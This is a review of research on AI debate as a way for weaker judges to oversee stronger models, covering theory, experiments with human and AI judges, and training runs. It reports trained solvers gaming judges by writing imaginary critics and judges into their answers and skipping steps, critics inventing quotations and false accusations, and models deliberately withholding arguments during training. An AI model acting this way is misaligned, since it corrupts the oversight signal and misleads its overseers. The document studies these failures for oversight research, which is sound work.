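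Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol has a guarantee that holds for each individual question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters (the best choice whatever the other does), so Bob doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice. The honest Alice must still be able to solve the smaller problems and find a stable way to split the claim, and the human's final judgment must be right.

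Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Any such protocol needs a number of judgments roughly proportional to ρ^d. Doing better would require knowing more about how those judgments work. The classic methods for this would involve examining human judgment as closely as if reading its code, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do that.

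Robust arguments may not need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, gives methods in which a single model proves its answer to the checker. According to Li and colleagues, these work if the result would hold even if a small share of the human judgments were wrong, or if the judgments have a particular algebraic structure. But they need a complete plan of the computation at the start, whereas in a debate Alice can split her claims as she goes.

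### From equilibrium to training

These proofs describe what happens when the debaters play well. A developer would also have to show that training had produced such debaters. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed this as a separate claim to prove in a 2025 outline of a safety argument based on debate. The institute was unsure whether the usual training method could reach the right equilibrium in a realistic time.

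A model might also deliberately avoid trying certain winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them. One possible test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably already playing close to her best. UK AISI did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case this way.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models in prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover split a claim about the answer into smaller claims, the estimator gave probabilities, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly to make its probabilities match those judgments, and trained the prover with reinforcement learning.

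Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the ones they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50%. Larger versions, with 3 and 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, didn't show a clear improvement either. The largest took four days for 120 rounds of training.

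Guan and Hou see a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the behavior that training produces. They say that their results don't refute the theory, but also that the failure is structural and not due to scale. The second claim is too strong. Even their largest model was small by current standards, the debates had few levels, and the judges' noisy verdicts would have made learning difficult under any rules. The prover never became skilled enough to test the protocol, and they did not test for obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that models can fail to find a good equilibrium even when the rules have one.

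### Learning an unknown judge

Perfect play also requires debaters to know what will persuade the judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue that a theory of debate must explain how debaters learn this (*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, 2026). They also expect AI's advantage over people to come more from learned facts about the world than from greater computing power. If so, proofs about which problems a judge can verify leave out much of what a supervisor needs to know.

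In the model, a Proposer answers a question in each round, a Responder argues against the answer, and both see the judge's verdict. Nobody tells the two players the correct answer. They know what kinds of judge are possible, but not which kind they have.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the Proposer can choose between two arguments. The strong argument leads the judge to the correct verdict whatever the Responder says, while the weak one leaves the judge to agree with the Responder. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument, and keeps them until it loses. It has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the Responder then agrees with the wrong answer, the Proposer keeps winning and never changes it. On average, at least a quarter of its answers are therefore wrong.

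Lechner and colleagues assess each strategy by its worst possible result. A Responder facing a perfect Proposer loses every round whatever it does, so by that standard agreeing is as good as any other strategy, even though a Responder that wants to win has no obvious reason to agree. They propose counting only the losses that the Responder could have avoided. The Responder then does best to contradict the Proposer, which makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. A Responder trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would probably also learn to contradict the Proposer, because contradicting a weak argument wins immediately.

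Even with the better measure, opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to learn the right answers make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers should consider training models to cooperate. But debate is meant for cases where nobody can reward a model directly for being right, and it is not clear what else would make two models cooperate to find the truth rather than to please the judge.

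Occasional wrong verdicts also do more damage here than in ordinary machine learning. If cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but the judge gives k wrong verdicts, their mistakes grow in proportion to k × d in the hardest cases. In ordinary machine learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes when k is large. Debaters who never see the correct answer have much more trouble working out which verdicts to ignore.

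## Debate compared with a single adviser and with unaided judgment

The models that Guan and Hou trained never became good enough debaters to test the rules of their game. Most other experiments have avoided this problem by using people or models that could already argue. They measured how often the judge reached the right answer. The debaters had no training on the judge's verdicts, so the results show how accurate debate is before the debaters have adapted much.

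### Stories the judge could not read

Early experiments used hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, whether each debater wrote one argument or could also reply to the other's. Their judges could skim the text for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments, and that the debaters may have made less useful claims because they hardly had to defend them.

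Michael and colleagues' judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted, which software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar arrangement in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The debating model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive.

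| Correct answers when the story was hidden | Judge alone | One consultant | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people arguing, people judging | – | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 arguing, people judging | – | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo arguing, people judging | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
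| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo arguing and judging | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Accuracy was not the only thing that mattered to Michael and colleagues. They scored their judges by

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who said 50% at the start and went home would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people, −1.24 for human consultants, and about −1.2 for both arrangements with GPT-4. By this measure only the debates between people were worth holding. The score punishes confident mistakes heavily, and a different charge for each round would move the averages, but it does show that a 74% success rate can conceal a lot of misplaced confidence.

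Khan and colleagues also varied the advisers' skill by selecting more persuasive arguments from sets of 16 drafts. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Selection helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one, while among consultants it mostly helped those defending a wrong answer. The model that selected the arguments was also the main AI judge, so accuracy in debates rose even under a mild form of optimising against a particular judge. Training optimises much more strongly than choosing the best of 16 drafts.

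### Why hidden information favours debate

A judge who can't read the story is close to guessing, so almost any genuine evidence will help. The answer may depend on one sentence in the story, and a debater can win by quoting it. The opponent can't alter the quotation, just as the builder in the disclosure example couldn't alter his foundation record. The judge only has to read the sentence and understand why it matters.

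Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by removing them. AI judges were less accurate when the debaters could only argue, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent events in the story. The judges were most accurate when the debaters could only quote. Much of debate's success here therefore came from finding and verifying evidence, so the results give weaker support to the idea that a judge can follow a difficult argument.

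When the judge can see all the information, they may be able to solve the problem without help. A debater can still point out a mistake, but can't produce a document the judge hasn't seen. If the judge can't tell whether the mistake is real, adding a second confident debater may just confuse them.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, and with unaided judgment. It used nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strength judged. Debate beat consultancy throughout. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, debate also beat unaided judgment, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did better when it could read the article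 itself.

On text questions with nothing hidden, the four judges differed:

| Judge | Debate compared with judging alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The two judges in the middle are the most relevant, because they were weaker than the debaters but could probably understand them. Their results suggest that debate helps slightly at best. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, since developers train models to answer questions directly but rarely to judge arguments. That is plausible and would be easy to test by training the judges.

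### A consultant who has to be wrong half the time

The gap between debate and consultancy depends heavily on how the consultant gets its answer. In the experiments described so far, the researchers assigned it the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A model that would have answered 84% of the questions correctly when choosing its own answers therefore gives good advice only 50% of the time.

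In a hypothetical example, a judge who hears only one adviser always agrees with it, while a judge who also hears an opponent accepts 90% of the adviser's right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones.

| | Researchers assign the answer (right 50% of the time) | Adviser chooses (right 84% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, single adviser | 50% | 84% |
| Correct verdicts, adviser and opponent | 70% | 84% |
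| Wrong answers accepted per 100 questions, single adviser | 50 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100 questions, adviser and opponent | 25 | 8 |

Adding the opponent halves the number of wrong answers the judge accepts in both columns, although it improves the total by 20 points in the first and not at all in the second. If the judge's verdict will be used as a reward, the number of wrong answers accepted matters more than the total, because each one trains the model to give more answers like it.

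Kenton and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked only at sessions in which the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, and judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. In the matching debates, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but rejected a few more of the right ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about as accurate in debate as in consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate in debate. With a hidden article, a consultant that chose its own answer led to more correct verdicts than a debate did.

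Michael and colleagues assigned each adviser an answer to defend because they designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, in which the model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Assigning right and wrong answers equally often also stops the judge from scoring well by trusting every adviser. Consultancy is therefore a reasonable test of how well a judge copes with a dishonest expert, but a poor estimate of what a developer would gain by adding an opponent to an ordinary assistant.

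A single AI assistant can be quite useful without a debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant before answering difficult questions. They did substantially better than they did without it, and also better than the assistant did alone.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without forced advocacy. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the debate version, a critic says whether it agrees with the proposer's solution, and both speak twice. In the comparison, the judge hears only the proposer. The judge sees the whole problem in both versions, so the critic has no hidden evidence to reveal.

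The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, a solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Software could check every solution, so Elasky and colleagues knew which verdicts were right.

They measured the judge with macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

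F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of solutions that rightly received the verdict, b is the number that wrongly received it, and c is the number that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all 100 is right 70% of the time, but scores 0.82 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", for a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who approves 60 of the good solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 bad ones is right 80% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

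Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Opus) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). The stronger model in each pair acted as both proposer and critic.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Gain in macro-F1 from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
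| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The 7.3-point figure is more reliable for the first pair. The simpler prompt improved the judge's performance with the proposer alone but barely changed it in debates, so about half of the original gain came from a badly worded prompt in the proposer-only comparison. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, which might shrink those gains too.

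In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of good solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same. A proposer's explanation makes a solution easier to believe whether or not the solution is right, but the critic gave the judge a specific reason for doubt, such as an input on which the program would fail. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not produce the same benefit, so the improvement didn't come merely from more text or more computing.

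### When a critic is worth having

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. If a critic claims that a program fails when the input is zero, a judge who checks will work through the program with that input, while one who only summarises will write that the proposer and the critic disagree and then pick whichever sounds better.

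In the reviewed transcripts where the judge reached the right verdict, judges in the three successful pairs did their own checking 88% to 100% of the time when they heard only the proposer, and 91% to 100% when they heard a full debate. In the other two pairs, the critic seems to have made judges check less often. The share fell from 82% with the proposer alone to 31% in a full debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

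In those two pairs, the critic also had little or no advantage over its judge at classifying solutions. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse, and the Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In all five pairs, the stronger model could check solutions better than it could produce them, so that ability alone was not enough.

It is unclear whether both conditions are necessary. Suppose a critic and a judge each classify 80% of solutions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They would disagree on 32 solutions in 100, and one of them would be right each time. If the judge investigated these disagreements and settled three-quarters of them correctly, it would be right 88% of the time, even though the critic was no more accurate than the judge. The gpt-oss judge might therefore have gained something from its critic if it had kept checking. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful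 pair, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues derived the conditions from the same five pairs they are meant to explain, and describe them as a hypothesis.

A developer could test new models for these conditions in advance, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. But measuring whether the critic beats the judge requires problems with known answers, and supervisors most need help with problems whose answers are unknown.

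Judges in the successful pairs also ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so on these tasks a developer could have got nearly the same labels from the critic alone. The judge's checking would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead, but these critics could say what they believed. The arrangement is therefore more like a second engineer reviewing a report than a contest between two lawyers.

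The rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement were about as accurate as those who saw the full debate, and in the successful pairs the two versions produced the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from one independent critique, which takes less work than a full debate. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also found that extra rounds of debate didn't help their AI judges. Longer debates may still matter for problems too large to check in one step, which the theoretical protocols use them for. They could also be useful in training, which Elasky et al. did not test.

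### Claims on which people already had opinions

Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead chose claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Of the 68 judges they recruited in the United States, half held mainstream views and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge said whether a claim was true, heard three rounds of argument from one or two copies of GPT-4o, and then answered again. The advisers could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

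| Correct answers before and after | Debate | One consultant |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups about equally. The consultant made the mainstream judges worse and the sceptical judges somewhat better. The paper is inconsistent about whether debate's advantage among sceptics was statistically significant.

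The main danger of the consultant was that it could talk judges out of correct answers. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of final answers were right. Judges also became overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies.

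These consultants also had to defend assigned answers. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges chose the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If judges had responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own answers, it would have needed to be right about 70% of the time for them to match the 70.1% accuracy they reached with debate. GPT-4o with a search engine might well manage that, although the claims it got wrong would probably also be harder for the judges.

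The order of the experiment may also have favoured debate. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, and by then they had more practice. They were only slightly more accurate before hearing any arguments, at 63.2% against 61.4%, but careful people may gain more from hearing two sides.

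### When judges ask the questions

Judges could question the advisers in several of these experiments, which makes the procedure look more inquisitorial. In the best direct test, Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge. Human judges were equally accurate either way, while AI judges did slightly worse with questions. Elasky and colleagues also found no significant effect in a pilot with one of their Qwen pairs, so they left questions out. Rahman and colleagues allowed questions in both debate and consultancy, so their results can't show what the questions contributed.

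A judge's questions may help more when the adviser has no opponent. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, AI judges became more accurate with more rounds, and consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing. The researchers suspect that asking more questions made the judges less deferential. But the consultant also presented more evidence in the extra rounds, so the questions may not have been the cause. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut their consultancies from three rounds to one.

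Human judges often knew what evidence they needed but couldn't get it. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues put the figure at 52% for human consultants. A consultant could answer a question with a genuine but harmless quotation and leave out the one that mattered. If no damaging quotation appeared, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding one or none existed. The judge in the cracked wall case has the same difficulty with a builder who may never have kept records.

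An opponent who has read the story can quote a sentence the other side left out without being asked. This probably explains why questions added so little to debates, where the judge seldom depended on one side to supply the evidence against itself. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debater with the right answer made the mistake of choosing poor quotations in 67% of the failed debates.

These experiments provide little evidence about procedures in which the judge leads the investigation. The judges could only question a partisan, who chose what to quote in reply. They could not search the story themselves or have a neutral party search it for them, so the experiments did not test how well an AI model would do as a neutral investigator.

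Judges who could read the text themselves came closest to having an investigator's powers. Khan and colleagues' AI judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, compared with 76% after a debate, and Kenton and colleagues' judges also did best with the article. A judge can read a story of roughly 5,000 words, but one supervising work based on thousands of documents, or on reasoning beyond its ability, would have to rely on somebody else to choose what it reads.

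## What AI debaters learn when they are trained to win

Untrained debaters have little chance to learn what a judge gets wrong, so experiments that train debaters on the judge's verdicts come closest to measuring how accurate debate remains once the debaters have adapted to the judge.

### The training loop

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model.

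In each round, the model acts as solver and writes a solution to a problem, ending in a final answer. The same model, given different instructions, then acts as critic and writes a critique. The judge reads both and gives eight verdicts on whether the final answer is correct. The solver and critic split the reward in proportion to the verdicts each wins. The training program then updates the model slightly before the next round, but the judge stays the same.

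In both roles, the model can reason in private before it writes what the judge will see. The program has the model write several critiques of one solution and compares their rewards to find out which critiques work. It does the same with solutions, so about half of each batch trains the solver and half trains the critic.

The critic is needed only for training. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that the developer afterwards keeps only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may even lie, as long as the solver ends up giving better answers. By this standard, training succeeds if the solver gets more problems right, even if the critiques are poor.

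The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was grading a solver that was better at math than it was.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues compared this arrangement with two others. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the program rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, regardless of the judge's verdict. This last arrangement shows roughly what the model could have learned from perfect verdicts.

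| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The critic closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge's verdicts and the true answers. That percentage is rough because it depends on a single run with true answers. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

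After its peak, accuracy fell with further training when there was no critic, but levelled off when there was one. This difference matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no true answers can't tell when a model has reached its peak and so can't stop training there.

To measure how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *a* be the number of right solutions the judge approves, *b* the wrong ones it approves, *c* the right ones it rejects and *d* the wrong ones it rejects. Then

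MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)).

A judge who is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In the invented example below, the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right at both stages, but by the later stage it has learned to sound convincing.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved (of 70) | 63 | 69 |
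| Wrong solutions approved (of 30) | 9 | 27 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 72% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Like macro-F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) drops sharply when a judge approves nearly everything, while the share of correct verdicts falls only to 72%. In the real experiment, the MCC fell steadily when the judge saw only solutions, but stayed stable for much longer when a critic took part.

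Debate took longer to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained the solver, and the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two roles stable. To see whether either role was still improving, they also paired the solver from one stage of training with the critic from a slightly earlier or later stage. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training, and the solver after about 40%. They found no clear sign of cycling, where old tactics return once the other side can no longer answer them. The pair may have settled near an equilibrium, or neither may have been able to find anything further that this judge would reward.

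### What the solver learned without an opponent

With no critic to contradict it, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or the absent critic in its own solution. It did this in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped difficult steps and sometimes declared the problem faulty. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

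One late example concerned a boss who puts nine letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types whichever letter is on top, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver answered 128, which is the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters are still in the pile. It had assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first after lunch. But she might have typed it before lunch, or it might arrive after she had typed some of the others, so the correct answer is 704.

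In its solution, the solver then described an imaginary critic who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who thought the logic was clean, and it predicted an "easy win". The real judge later repeated the argument and approved it.

Tricks like these carry over easily from one problem to another. When the program used true answers, the model earned much higher rewards on the training problems than on new ones, because some of what it learned applied only to the problems it had practised on. The gap was much smaller with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge makes the same mistakes on every kind of problem, whereas a mathematical technique may help with only a few. Similarly, a large building firm that learns which engineers a court trusts benefits in every later case, whatever the defect. The smaller gap also suggests that a few problems on which the judge is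 easy to fool could affect how a model behaves on many others.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the solver had to present its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply. The researchers think the format took effort away from the mathematics.

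### What the critic learned

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether the numbers in a problem could be complex. A quibble sometimes won one or two of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

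The best critiques gave the judge something specific to check. In one problem, the solver was asked for the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86. The correct answer is about 15.97, so the number looked plausible. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the solver had relied on a value that could not occur. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge checked the steps and dismissed the claim.

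With a critic present, the solver didn't develop the impersonation trick, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty. Kenton and colleagues can't say exactly how the critic prevents hacking. It may simply be that a solution full of imaginary praise does badly when a real critic follows it.

The critic's main difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and rewarded the critic based on the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

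### Keeping the critic from winning everything

All the main results depended on a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs with no limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every case, because the judge tended to believe longer text. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, because it lost almost regardless of what it wrote and so couldn't learn from its reward which of its solutions were right.

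The critic also has the advantage of speaking second. It can attack the weakest point of a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. A solver who could reply would face the same problem as the slow speaker in policy debate, because an accusation usually takes fewer words to make than to answer.

Kenton and colleagues tried limiting the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words. A critic that wrote more lost reward in proportion to the excess, but its private reasoning was not limited. The solver's accuracy was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and occasionally dominated the debate.

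The 150-word limit on the critic means that the judge may miss mistakes that take longer to explain. A wrong step in algebra is usually easy to point to, but it would be much harder to explain in 150 words why a long research plan rests on a misreading of earlier results.

A suitable limit may also be hard to find on other tasks. The researchers had the true answers, so they could see that accuracy collapsed without a limit and held up with a limit of 150 words. A developer without true answers would notice if a critic won every case, but would find it harder to tell whether a milder imbalance came from bad solutions or from a judge who was too easily persuaded. Kenton and colleagues think that, with present models and rules, debaters will learn to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

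### When a rebuttal helps

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge sooner than it had exploited the normal one.

Adding a critic helped, but the critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the weakened judge. Nearly all of the critic's valid criticisms were about copying errors.

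The researchers then let the solver write a rebuttal. The judge's MCC held up better, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The solver argued unfairly too, using capitals and making accusations against the critic, but the judge went back to discussing the mathematics. Much of the improvement may have come from the solver being able to expose invented quotations easily, by pointing out that the solution contains no such sentence.

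The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, which already worked through the solution on its own. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that untrained debaters' rebuttals didn't change the verdicts of judges who checked critics' claims. An extra round therefore seems most useful when the judge depends on the parties for work it can't do alone. The extra round also adds to the cost of training, so a developer would want to test the judge before adding one.

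### Instructions and rewards

The standard instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and never misled the judge. Another version told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, critics with either set of instructions attacked nearly every solution, because a critic that confirmed a correct one gave up its reward.

Instructions to mislead also lost their effect during training. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and give a wrong final answer. At first the solvers obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Later they ignored the instruction and solved the problems, apparently because this was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. They eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as solvers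 with ordinary instructions.

The critic didn't have the same incentive to become honest. When the researchers told it to mislead the weakened judge, it continued to invent arithmetic errors throughout training, because the judge kept accepting them. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, but the solver improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

In each case, the instructions affected how the model behaved at the start, and the reward determined how it behaved later. This suggests that training can correct a solver with bad instructions, provided that right answers are easier to defend than wrong ones. It also suggests that instructing a critic to be honest may not keep it honest. The test was fairly mild, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to change than one that had only been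 given an instruction.

### Earlier and parallel experiments

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assigned each debater an answer to defend about a story the judge could not read. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, by having it write two speeches for the same side and making it more likely to produce the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts. Before that training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with an untrained consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right in only half of the cases.

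When Arnesen and colleagues trained AI debaters, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a consultant produced no such improvement. The judge also did nearly as well when it read speeches by two consultants who defended opposite answers and never saw each other's arguments. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from letting the judge compare two cases, and the debaters' replies to each other added less. Because the researchers assigned the answers, they couldn't tell whether training would make a model choose better ones.

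In 2026, another team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve and criticise competition problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver improved more with a critic than without one, but after about 50 rounds the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotional language. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

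A solver can learn from a harsh judge if right solutions still earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose the judge approves 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution then earns 0.25 more reward on average, which is a useful signal even though the judge rejects most right solutions. A lenient judge who approves 98% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones gives a difference of only 0.03. A harsh judge becomes useless when it rejects everything, which is roughly what happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

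The two teams' results differ partly because of the problems they chose. Qwen could already solve most of its problems, so the team limited its reasoning to keep them difficult. When the team also used Qwen as the judge, its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, and the versions with and without a critic gave similar results. The Gemini model had more to learn in both roles and enough ability to learn it, unlike Guan and Hou's much smaller models in prover-estimator debate. The word limit and the judge's strength are other likely causes. Gemini's critic also exploited the judge when the critic had no word limit, and it bluffed and invented quotations when the judge was weaker. The Qwen results come from a single set of runs, and the team had worked more on the instructions for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

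Researchers can study adaptation more cheaply, without training a model, by having it write many arguments and selecting the ones the judge rates highest. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this in 2026 with 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 pieces of text at a cost of roughly $500.

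The strength of the selection depends on how many solutions the solver can choose from. If it draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and submits the one the judge likes best, the chance that it submits the solution ranked r from the bottom is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The same method can select the most damaging critiques.

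On the programming problems, when there was no critic, selecting solutions to convince the judge made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the formal proofs, where letting the model think for longer worked better than debate. Selecting stronger critiques did not significantly change accuracy in any of the three areas.

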